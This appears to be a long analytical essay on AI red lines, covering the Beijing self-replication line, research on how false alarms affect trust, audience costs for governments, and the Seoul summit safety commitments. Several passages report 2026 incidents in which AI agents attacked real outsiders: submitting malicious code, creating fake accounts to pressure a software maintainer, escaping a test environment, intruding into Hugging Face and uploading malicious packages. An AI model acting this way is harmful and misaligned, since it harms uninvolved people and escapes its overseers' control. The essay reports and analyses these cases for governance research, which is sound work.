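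Anthropic advised making devices harder to break into and, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), preparing for a world where such replicators "are here to stay". This is sensible security advice, but it treats replication as a hazard to manage, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted to rule it out.

### Cyberattacks on real targets

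The Fudan and Palisade experiments ran on machines the researchers controlled, but in July 2026 AI agents acted against outsiders. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of cyber skills. The *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters.

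AISI gave more detail in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. That July, OpenAI had also confirmed that its model had intruded into Hugging Face's systems.

The Beijing line rules out any system with the ability to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Whether these incidents crossed the line depends on four parts of that sentence.

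The first is autonomy. AISI's staff had set the agents a cyber task but had not approved action against these people. The agents acted autonomously if that means nobody directed the individual steps, but probably not if it means they decided to attack when no human had asked for an attack of any kind. The OpenAI case is easier to call autonomous, because the model left the environment that was supposed to contain it.

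For the red line to have been crossed, the agents must also have executed a cyberattack. Getting into another company's systems without permission is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense of the word. Submitting malicious code to a project is at least an attempted one, but the statement does not mention attempts, and an attack would normally have to succeed to result in serious losses.

The case for a breach is weakest on harm. AISI reported no harm, and the signatories did not specify how large a loss must be to count as serious. The maintainer had to deal with fake accounts and may trust new contributors less, but few people would consider that equivalent to a serious financial loss. The Hugging Face intrusion would meet this condition only if someone could show that it caused comparable damage. If the red line is about events, Anthropic or OpenAI could reasonably say that these events fall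 short of it.

But the signatories again wrote "able to", and a model that breaks into a company's systems and leaves them intact may well have been able to wreck them. On this reading, the incidents are good evidence that some models have crossed the line or are close to it. They are not proof, because breaking in and causing serious losses can take different skills.

The sentence does not mention intent, so a developer could not excuse a crossing by saying that its model mistook a real target for part of a simulation. When AISI replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. That is troubling evidence about the model, but whether the model crossed the line does not depend on what it was told.

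The signatories wanted to place the burden of proof on developers, which would help here. Anthropic would have to show that Mythos 5 could not cause serious losses, and until it did, people would treat an unclear incident as a breach. Developers would then gain much less from vague wording, though someone would still have to rule on whether a developer had proved its case. The signatories proposed an international audit, with access to world markets depending on the result, but they had no power to set one up.

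### Precise lines and vague ones

Many AI researchers share these doubts about how to write a red line. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, about AI that could automate AI research. The researchers were divided on whether red lines were a good way to govern such AI, and even supporters expected practical problems. Almost all favoured making companies more transparent. Only about one in seven of the people invited took part, and the sample was not random, so the interviews are better evidence of the researchers' reasons than of how common each opinion is.

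A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of runaway self-improvement. A regulator can check whether a model reached a certain score on a benchmark, but a model that reached it might be harmless, while one that did badly on the benchmark might be dangerous in a way its designers had not thought of. An abstract line can be too broad. One of the researchers pointed out that "self-improvement" could cover an AI that slightly improves the efficiency of a compiler, the software that turns code into something a computer can run.

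They also worried that a line could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to help. A researcher at a leading company thought that any threshold set in advance would look "pretty silly" once systems had passed it and life had gone on. The Fudan result fits this complaint. Systems passed a concrete test two years ago, and there are no public reports of the uncontrolled population of AIs that Pan and colleagues feared might eventually follow.

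This is a good argument against treating one test as the whole of a danger, but a weaker one against precise lines in general. A precise line can be set deliberately low as an early alarm, so that crossing it leads to closer inspection instead of an immediate ban. AISI's component tasks would suit this purpose, since a model's failure on them was reassuring even though a pass proved little. A line set this low will produce some false alarms. A former researcher at a leading company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". They are crude, but it is difficult to argue around a rule that everyone can check.

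The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* avoids the drafting problem by containing no binding list of lines. It can therefore be criticized for asking for less than the Beijing group had written down 18 months earlier. A government can agree that AI needs red lines without accepting any limits on its own companies, and a government that dislikes the idea has nothing specific to object to. The campaign's workshops have since settled on six areas, but these are subjects for negotiation, not limits.

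The organisers have a reasonable defence. Hundreds of signatories from different professions would probably have disagreed about a detailed list, and diplomats are more likely to accept wording they negotiated themselves. An appeal to begin negotiations doesn't need the precision of a treaty. Still, if the campaign continues into 2027 without a list, it will be asking governments to commit to red lines it hasn't specified after more than a year.

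Vague wording is safer for an issuer that cares mainly about its own reputation, because nobody can prove that the line was in the wrong place or embarrass the issuer by crossing it. But vagueness also protects every company and government that the issuer hoped to restrain, which makes it a poor choice for a group that wants to prevent a disaster. Precise wording exposes the issuer to ridicule if systems cross the line harmlessly, but it gives journalists and voters a clear standard to which they can hold any company or government that adopts the line.

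Much of the vagueness in the Beijing statement is also avoidable. "Unduly" may never have an exact meaning, but the replication dispute was about whether an order counts as approval, whether the system has to gain access to the new machine by itself, and whether a copy of a different model counts. A short list of definitions could settle all three questions, and it could also name a body to judge doubtful cases and set a date for revising the test. Scientists can write the definitions without any enforcement power, although only a government could make developers accept the body's judgement.

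## What scientists and campaign groups lose

A precise red line lets anyone check whether the people who declared it were right. Scientists and campaign groups who only ask others to act have no threat to carry out, so they cannot incur an audience cost in Fearon's sense. But people may still decide these scientists and groups have poor judgement and stop listening to them. Whether that would be fair depends on whether anyone crosses the line and what happens afterwards.

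### Judging an issuer after a breach

Suppose researchers say that building a certain kind of AI carries a 10% chance of disaster, while sceptics put the chance at 1%. A listener who cannot tell which group is better informed gives each a 50% chance of being right. A company then builds the system and nothing bad happens. Both groups considered this the most likely outcome, so the listener has learned very little. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that the researchers are right falls from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%.

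The researchers would lose far more if they had sounded more certain. The table gives the listener's new estimate of the chance that the researchers, rather than the sceptics, were right.

| Chance of disaster the researchers gave | After one harmless breach | After ten harmless breaches | After a disaster at the first breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 28% | 91% |
| 50% | 34% | 0.1% | 98% |
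| 90% | 9% | Almost 0% | 99% |

These numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that every breach is a separate test. If ten companies built nearly identical systems, their breaches would be closer to one test than to ten. Some harms also take years to appear, so a breach that looks harmless in its first year may later prove harmful.

The nearest real case is the Beijing red line on self-replication. On one reading of its wording, systems at Fudan University crossed it in 2024, with no reported harm outside the laboratory. The signatories wanted a limit in place before the danger became serious and had not said that the first self-copying system would cause a catastrophe, so a fair listener should think only slightly less of their judgement. Anyone who had predicted immediate loss of control should lose much more credibility.

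If harm follows a breach, the issuer deserves credit for warning of it, but not automatically for its other predictions. If an AI agent broke into a company's network, for example, the break-in would support warnings about AI cyberattacks. It would be weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction, and no evidence that a six-month pause or a UN treaty was the right remedy.

An issuer is hardest to judge when nobody crosses its red line. According to Mackie's *Crying Wolf* (2011), in the original version of the fable about the boy who cried wolf, the wolf was real every time. The villagers made so much noise running to help that they scared it away before they saw it, so they concluded that the boy was lying. Scientists whose red line works could easily be disbelieved in the same way, because the public will see only that no disaster happened.

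We would also expect a quiet outcome if the danger never existed. To tell the difference, a listener would need some sign that a developer could have crossed the line and held back, such as a company stopping a project when its tests reached the agreed threshold. Without one, the listener has little reason to think better or worse of the issuer. Mackie's later briefing note, *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), compares a sound warning to fire insurance, which isn't a mistake just because the house didn't burn down.

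### What false alarms do to later warnings

People do not always reason like the listener in the example. Shlomo Breznitz did the standard early work on how people react when a warning comes to nothing. In the experiments he described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), people expected an electric shock, and he recorded both their fear and whether they did anything to protect themselves. In one design, participants went through three successive warnings and had three minutes to act. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz then changed how long people had to decide, to see whether a false alarm could reduce their fear without reducing their precautions.

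LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied a more everyday danger. Their 354 participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost, with advice from a computerised aid. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, participants became less likely to follow the advice when the aid gave nine extra false alarms, which made 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt (68%) wrong. It is perhaps surprising that the effect was only moderate, given how often the recommendations were wrong.

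Tornado warnings are the best test outside the laboratory, because about three in four American warnings are false alarms and the ratio varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. However, Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people had ignored a warning.

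For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households within a few weeks of 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010 and completed 804 interviews. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. Their estimate implies that a false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher reduces the odds of acting by about 18%. However, only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and women and older people were overrepresented.

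A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of twelve southeastern states in 2016 and matched their answers to county records. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. After false alarms, 58% said they became more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44% said they became more critical of those warnings. People mostly felt relieved and grateful after a false alarm, and no angrier than they had felt at the warning itself.

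These results are hard to reconcile. Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent storm, when memories were fresh, while Lim and colleagues relied partly on older memories and on people's predictions of what they would do next time. People often predict that they will act more responsibly than they actually do. But the earlier research that Trainor and colleagues reviewed, on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes, mostly found no effect either. The safest reading is that repeated false alarms sometimes reduce people's response, but much less reliably than the fable suggests.

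It is also unclear how the effect could work, because hardly anyone in tornado country seems to know how often local warnings are false alarms. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and Lim and colleagues summarise his later research as finding that people respond in proportion to how likely they think the danger is. But respondents in the southeastern surveys put the false alarm ratio at 39% on average, when it was close to 88%, and their guesses bore no relation to the records. In the telephone interviews, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10. People who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. An audience that already likes a group of scientists may therefore forgive many of their errors, and a hostile one may count errors that never happened.

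People also distinguish between honest mistakes and careless ones. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable forecast that did not come true, but 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued, including a few who said forecasters lied. Mackie's briefing note advises agencies to explain why a false alarm happened, because people who understand the reason usually respond just as well to the next warning. Otherwise, people may hesitate. After the emergency siren in the town of Carnation kept going off by mistake, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether the danger was real, although she knew that waiting was probably the wrong decision.

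Keeping quiet can damage trust too. Lim and colleagues cite research in which tornadoes that forecasters failed to predict also reduced trust in the National Weather Service. A scientist who worries about looking foolish should weigh that risk against the risk of having said nothing before a disaster.

### Failed forecasts and scientists' reputations

One wrong warning hardly matters to a weather forecaster, who issues many, but a scientist may be famous for a single prediction. Iben Browning gave a 50% chance of a major earthquake in the central United States on December 3, 1990, and none occurred. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *December 3, 1990* describes him as a retired climatologist and business consultant. His theory about the moon's pull deserved to lose credibility, and nearly all seismologists had rejected it beforehand. Even so, the encyclopedia credits him with making people in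 the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them.

The forecaster's reputation and the public's *belief in the danger* (how likely people think the hazard is real) can therefore move in different directions. The sociologist John Farley and his team surveyed residents four times, before and after Browning's date, about earthquake risk and what they had done to prepare. No one seems to have run similar surveys for an AI warning, although it would not be difficult. The Global Call's deadline at the end of December is an obvious occasion.

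The damage may also fall on people other than those who raised the alarm. Mazur reviewed public alarms over technology, including nuclear weapons testing and birth control pills, 30 to 50 years later to see which had been justified. He pointed out that regulators lose credibility when officials act quickly on a warning that turns out to be false. If governments had halted AI research over a danger that proved imaginary, ministers might have lost more credibility than the scientists who persuaded them.

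All this research concerns alarms that proved wrong. It cannot show what happens to scientists who are right but ignored by governments, as many AI researchers think they are. A tornado warning is also an instruction to the people who hear it, and they learn within about an hour whether it was correct. People who hear about an AI red line can usually do nothing but hope that a government acts, and they may wait years to find out whether the danger was real.

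### How a group without power becomes believable

Campaign groups cannot back their statements with military force, so political scientists have asked what else makes them believable. *The Credibility of Transnational NGOs*, a book edited by Peter Gourevitch, David Lake and Janice Gross Stein, is mostly about organisations that monitor other people or deliver aid far from their donors. Its opening chapter, *Beyond virtue* (2012), begins with the usual answer, that people trust non-governmental organisations because they seem to have good motives. That trust can be fragile, since a large organisation also has a budget and a brand to protect.

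Independence is one remedy. The book's concluding chapter, *Credibility and compromises* (2012), contrasts two ethical labels for hand-woven rugs. Consumers were reluctant to support Kaleen because manufacturers sponsored or controlled it. Rugmark's inspections were hard for buyers to observe, but it also paid for schools, which people could see. A group with no real commitment would probably not have paid for them, although the schools did not prove that any particular rug met the standard.

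AI researchers face an awkward version of this problem because the people who know most about frontier models often work for the companies that build them. Employees who warn about AI have inside knowledge but also a salary and perhaps shares, while outside academics are more independent but may not have seen the newest systems. The Global Call's organisers sensibly collected signatures from both groups, although a suspicious reader can still point to the signatories from OpenAI and Anthropic.

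Resigning deals with part of the suspicion. Futrelle (2026) reported in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". In Fearon's terms, giving up a job at a leading AI company is a sunk cost. It is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because sincere people can be wrong about the future.

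Outsiders need something they can check to judge whether a claim is accurate. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company brought in independent researchers, who published a 91-page report. According to Futrelle, they found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and left tens of thousands of messages on boards the agents had built for themselves. The report is more useful to a doubtful reader than another open letter, because other experts can look for errors in it. The same is true of outside researchers' report that OpenAI's agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a store of shared software. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been there but called their actions "benign".

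One group's carelessness can also hurt other groups. Friendly critics faulted Kiva, a website that lets people make small loans to borrowers in poorer countries, for oversimplifying how its lending worked. They feared that people would lose faith in microfinance in general. AI campaigners have the same reason to correct an ally who presents a 10% risk as a certainty.

Even a campaign that does all this may fail, because its opponents may want something different. *Credibility and compromises* concludes that an NGO needs credibility to change society, but that credibility does not guarantee success. If governments miss the Global Call's deadline, that alone will not show that they disbelieved the signatories. Trump's objection to global governance, for example, would stand even if he thought the danger was real.

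### What happened to the people who asked for a pause

The best-known request to go unheeded is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published in March 2023. It asked every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. Thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer paused, and no government required it.

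The organisers kept their access to governments. The British government invited FLI to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park that November, and Bengio went on to chair an international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned there. In September 2026 FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York on autonomous weapons with six governments, the UN human rights office and the Red Cross, according to the web page that carries Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). This does not prove that the letter helped, since politicians were paying far more attention to AI in general, but it is evidence against the idea that being ignored had discredited the people who asked.

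People also remained willing to sign. In October 2025 FLI organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and collected more than 100,000 signatures, several times as many as in 2023. The increase suggests that FLI could still find supporters after the first failure, but it does not measure trust, because the two texts and their publicity differed.

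A campaign group's finances are a poor guide to its public support. FLI had more than 35 full-time staff by September 2026, but it had received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from one donor, Vitalik Buterin, in 2021. A group with reserves that large could lose most of its public support without dismissing anyone. A smaller organisation that depends on annual grants would be a better test.

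There is no good before-and-after measurement of public trust in FLI or its signatories. Polls on whether people are worried about AI are not a substitute, because someone can become more worried about AI while thinking less of those who asked for a pause.

Musk was more open to a charge of inconsistency than the organisers were, and the charge is much stronger against him than against Bengio. He founded a rival AI company, xAI, in the same year that he signed the letter. The organisers had made a demand that others refused, but Musk himself chose to join the race.

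In September 2026 Amodei, whose company was among those FLI had asked to pause, made a similar request, writing that developers must slow the improvement of their models. Altman and Musk endorsed his call, according to Millar's *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (2026). This only partly vindicates the 2023 signatories, who had asked for a pause at GPT-4. The catastrophe they feared did not happen in the following three years, so their critics can still say that they asked too early. The signatories can reply that companies would have been better prepared in 2026 if they had spent the requested six-month pause working on safety.

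### Reactions after the summer of 2026

The incidents of July and August looked like what AI safety researchers had been warning about for years, whether or not they met the wording of any red line. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the Hugging Face report, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Someone who had thought such an attack almost impossible should have become much more willing to listen to the people who expected it.

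Coxon's resignation apparently got the attention of some politicians and journalists. Futrelle reports that it set off new demands for regulation in Washington, where the Republican majority in Congress had earlier tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate was considering the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill to make developers build systems that people can slow or shut down. Within a week of the resignation, *Time* published *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), a story on the industry's growing alarm. In a written response to the September debates at the UN, Aguirre, who heads FLI, praised the "groundswell" of concern among world leaders and asked for much more than a pause. He wanted licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to work on AI that improves itself.

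The incidents may have persuaded people by themselves, and those who had warned earlier may have gained attention without gaining much trust. A senator who reads that AI agents have attacked real companies does not need to trust FLI to want a law. To distinguish the effect of the incidents from a rise in trust, pollsters would have had to ask the same people about particular researchers before and after July. Press coverage cannot show the difference, and it tends to favour whoever is making news.

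Other people became no more inclined to believe the warnings. Futrelle, who wanted progressives to take the incidents seriously, complained that surprisingly many left-wing critics of AI dismissed the reports as marketing by companies eager to show how powerful their products were. Some of them called Coxon's posts a publicity stunt. Futrelle gives no figures, so his account does not show how common this view was outside social media.

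The suspicion that a warning is marketing is reasonable when a chief executive describes his own company's product as dangerously powerful, because investors may hear that as good news and strict rules could burden smaller competitors. It makes far less sense for Coxon, who told the public that his former employers could not be trusted, and it does not apply to academics and campaigners who sell no AI. Critics who apply it to every warning ignore who is giving the warning. The suspicion also fits poorly with disclosures that a company's own agents attacked other people's systems, because these give customers and regulators reason to be wary.

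Jason Millar makes a more serious criticism. He accepts that companies have lost control of their models, but thinks decades of talk about extinction worked as a "sleight of hand" that drew money and regulators' attention towards a disaster that was always in the future. Meanwhile, AI systems were already spreading misinformation, encouraging suicides and helping criminals. Other researchers had predicted those harms and proposed ways to reduce them. On this account, the people who warned of extinction could be right about the danger and still deserve to lose influence, because they made it easier to neglect the problems that lead to it.

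Millar is right that researchers who study privacy, deception and bias also gave earlier warnings, and the events of 2026 supported them at least as well. He is less convincing about cause and effect. Companies had strong commercial reasons to resist regulation regardless of warnings about extinction, and the European Union passed an AI law aimed largely at present harms while those warnings were loudest. His description of existential risk as "a fervent call to inaction" also fits badly with FLI's demands, because licensing and liability would apply to a chatbot that harms someone today.

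The latest warnings are riskier for the people who made them than the Global Call was, because several include dates or numbers. Coxon wrote that people in the industry sincerely believe AI could cause human extinction by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. If that hasn't happened by 2036, Hubinger's estimate will still be defensible, as the table above suggests, but it will be hard to get people to remember the number he gave. Trump has already recast a forecast of 1.5 degrees of warming as a promise that everyone would be dead.

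## What governments, summits and companies lose

Scientists who ask others to act mainly risk their reputation for good judgement. Governments and AI companies risk something closer to an audience cost, because they can do what a red line requires and people can blame them if they don't. But a government does not necessarily face that cost when someone else drew the line. When researchers in Shanghai reported that AI systems had crossed the Beijing line on replication, the president of France did not risk losing votes, because France had never accepted that line and few French voters had heard of it.

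### When voters would blame a government

A government will probably lose much support for ignoring a breach only if four conditions hold. It must have adopted the red line, since otherwise it can say it promised nothing. The public must know about the line and the breach. People must blame the breach on the government's inaction rather than on the developer or a foreign country. They must also have already wanted the government to act, because leaders in past crises suffered for inaction mainly when the public favoured the action they had threatened.

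Suppose a government would lose 20 points of approval if every voter met all four conditions. That figure is invented but close to the penalty for an empty threat in the surveys. Some voters fail each condition, so each percentage below is a share of the voters who met all the previous ones.

| Invented case | Think the government adopted the line | Know of the breach | Blame the government | Wanted action | Approval lost |
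|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four links strong | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 8.2 points |
| Hardly anyone hears of the breach | 80% | 10% | 80% | 80% | 1.0 point |
| All four links middling | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.3 points |

In the first case, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 leaves 41% of voters, and 41% of 20 points is a loss of 8.2 points. In the second case, low awareness alone cuts that loss by nearly 90%. Raising one of the other three links to 100% would then add only about a quarter of a point to the loss, while raising awareness to 80% would make it eight times as large. The illustration leaves out how strongly people feel, so it understates the danger from a small group of angry donors or members of parliament.

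Most governments are unlikely to take much blame for a breach, because it will usually happen at a private company in another country. AISI's incident in July was unusual because the institute is part of the British government, so ministers could hardly claim that it had nothing to do with them. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten test runs.

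A government can also meet the first condition without help from scientists. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new British government pledged to regulate AI but has concentrated on attracting American investment instead. The government made that pledge itself, so whether breaking it does any damage depends on the other three conditions.

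Wilkinson and colleagues, who write for the London think tank Chatham House, expect rapid progress on international rules only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They compare AI with nuclear power, where the Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on safety norms that experts had long wanted. In the illustration, a disaster would strengthen two links at once, because people would hear about it and want something done. If both rose from 20% to 80%, the government's loss would be 16 times as large. But voters would also be angry about the disaster itself, even at governments that had never adopted a red line. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties that contain red lines in advance, so that governments have something to sign when that pressure comes.

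### A broken trade agreement

The surveys about empty threats concerned war. Experiments on broken international agreements are closer to the situation of a government that has signed a declaration on AI, because they measure how people react when their leader breaks a commitment to other countries.

Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, recruited about 3,500 Americans through Mechanical Turk and told them about a fictional American manufacturer of metal brackets that was losing customers to a cheaper European rival. All respondents read that the president was considering import restrictions and that the company would have to lay people off without them. Chaudoin randomly varied the argument against the restrictions. One group read that they would violate free trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization. Another read that they would lead to job losses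 at construction companies, a third read only that the costs would outweigh the benefits, and a fourth read no opposing argument. In every version, the president imposed the restrictions.

Approval was 68.8% among those who read no opposing argument and 58.0%, nearly 11 points lower, among those who read about the broken agreements. The warning about construction jobs made almost no difference. The vague argument lowered approval by about 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

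The overall result in Chaudoin's survey resembles an ordinary audience cost, but most of the effect came from respondents who had no opinion on free trade.

| Respondent's view of free trade | Approved, no opposing argument | Approved, told of broken agreements | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should encourage it | 57.6% | 52.4% | 5.2 points |
| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | 14.0 points |
| Government should discourage it | 95.2% | 88.9% | 6.3 points |

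Supporters of free trade already had a reason to dislike the restrictions, and opponents liked them too much to care about the agreements. Respondents' views on trade explained about 11 times as much of the variation in approval as the argument they had read. Chaudoin (2014) concludes that people's existing preferences limit how far audience costs can influence policymakers.

This pattern is uncertain. Even the 14-point drop narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. The drops for people with no opinion and for supporters of free trade differ by about 9 points, and the reported p-values imply a standard error of about the same size, so the difference could easily be chance. A follow-up gives better support. Chaudoin first asked half of the respondents leading questions about unemployment and foreign competition, to turn them against free trade. The news about broken agreements then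 lowered approval by only 2.4 points in that group, compared with 10 points among the rest.

The experiment complicates the fourth condition. People who already wanted a government to enforce an AI red line are the most likely to be angry when it doesn't, but most of them would have been angry even if it had never promised to. A broken promise may instead change the minds of people who had never thought much about the subject. There may be many of them when the subject is AI capability limits, which are more obscure than tariffs, but they are also the least likely to hear that a government has ignored a declaration.

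In another follow-up, with about 500 respondents, Chaudoin tested why people disapprove of breaking an agreement. He told some that the president would be going back on America's word, others that Europe would retaliate, and others that a court would rule the restrictions illegal. Each reason lowered approval by 10 to 12 points, but only retaliation and illegality had statistically significant effects. Nobody can sue a government for ignoring an AI summit declaration, and other countries are unlikely to retaliate with tariffs. A government that breaks soft law therefore mainly faces the criticism that it went back on its word, the one reason whose effect was not statistically significant in this experiment.

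### Shaming over the Paris climate agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement is a closer model for AI declarations. Each country sets its own target for reducing emissions and faces no legal or economic penalty for missing it. Other governments can only criticise. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz tested whether such criticism could turn voters against a government that fell short.

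Tingley and Tomz ran their main experiment in autumn 2018 with 2,884 American respondents. All read about a future in which the United States joined the agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25%. They randomly varied what the government did next and whether many countries said that the United States should be ashamed of itself.

| What the government did after pledging a 25% cut | Approved, no shaming | Approved, with shaming |
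|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Passed laws that cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Passed laws that cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism from abroad, a government could get most of the credit for keeping its promise by making only a fifth of the promised cut. Keeping the promise in full earned only 9 more points of approval. If other countries criticised the government only when it fell short, the gap grew to about 30 points. Shaming hardly affected approval of a government that did nothing, because respondents already disapproved.

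Governments could also limit the damage by what they said afterwards. In a second experiment, when the government admitted that its critics were right, apologised and promised to do more, the effect of shaming on the small cut fell from 22 points to 8. In a third, the government told other countries not to meddle, which helped much less. Tingley and Tomz point out that an apology may not work for long if the government still does nothing. They also found that criticism from allies was no more effective than criticism from other countries, and that Democrats responded to criticism more than Republicans.

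This suggests that governments that have signed AI declarations are most vulnerable to criticism when they take token measures. Many signatories have founded an institute to study AI models without giving it power over the companies that build them, which looks more like the 5% cut than like doing nothing. But critics of climate policy could compare two numbers, whereas no AI declaration sets a target that precise, so a minister can call almost any measure progress. The researchers also showed respondents the shaming, which many would have missed in real life.

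The experiment is less informative about governments that refuse to sign, because the United States was a member in every version. Only 17% approved of doing nothing, but the results don't show how much of the disapproval was about the pledge and how much was about climate change. A government that stays out, as the United States has done by rejecting global rules for AI, avoids the charge of breaking its word, but voters who wanted limits can still punish it for the policy.

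Refusal also has exceptions. Segerie of CeSIA, an organiser of the Global Call, noted that Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that his administration would pioneer an AI verification system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. Trump made that promise himself, so critics could hold him to it.

These experiments give a government some reason not to sign anything it doesn't expect to carry out, and a stronger reason to use vague language in whatever it does sign.

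### What governments and companies promised at Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, governments and companies made promises on the same subject with the same deadline. The summit is the best available case of what happens when powerful bodies adopt something like a red line and then miss the deadline.

On the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a general declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further the next day, agreeing for the first time to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They said a model could reach such a threshold if it could meaningfully help people seeking chemical or biological weapons,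 or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deception or autonomous replication. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

The ministers set themselves only "the ambition of developing proposals" with companies and researchers, for discussion before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A government could meet that commitment with a discussion paper. The ministers did not agree to stop a model that reached a threshold, or even to set the thresholds by a certain date.

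Sixteen companies promised much more. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces their text, which contains eight numbered commitments. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models, define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. By the Paris summit, each company would publish a safety framework setting this out.

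This is a red line with a penalty that the company imposes on itself. The text also requires that outsiders be able, in principle, to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate". It can withhold commercially sensitive details, and it can change its approach as the science develops if it publishes its reasons.

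### Who met the deadline

The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and it seems to have made some difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul, but by May 2025 twelve companies had published one, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports. More than half of the frameworks that existed by that November dated from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Companies that had shown little sign of writing a framework wrote one around the time they had promised.

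By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, the list of signatories had grown to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that month that eight of them had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai).

A company could also publish something and still fall short. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, checked the sixteen original signatories just after the summit and judged that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) later made a more detailed assessment in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint was that the wording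 was often too vague to predict what a company would do, or to establish afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

The companies that missed the deadline faced few consequences. The Seoul text contains no penalty, and the eight late companies were still on the list of signatories in November. The governments that had announced the commitments were in a poor position to complain, because they did not unveil shared thresholds in Paris either. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China, which had stayed out at Seoul, signed the Paris summit's statement.

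Changes of government made the ministers' promise even easier to forget. The British Conservatives, who had co-hosted the Seoul summit, lost office less than two months later, and the United States had a new president by the time of the Paris summit. Audience costs fall on the leader who made the promise, so a successor can treat a summit declaration as someone else's idea. Companies have less of an excuse, since most of those that signed at Seoul still had the same management by the Paris summit.

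The best-known attempt to hold a company to the Seoul text came in August 2025, when sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing detailed results of its safety tests, and published its first document about them weeks later. The company replied that it was keeping its promises.

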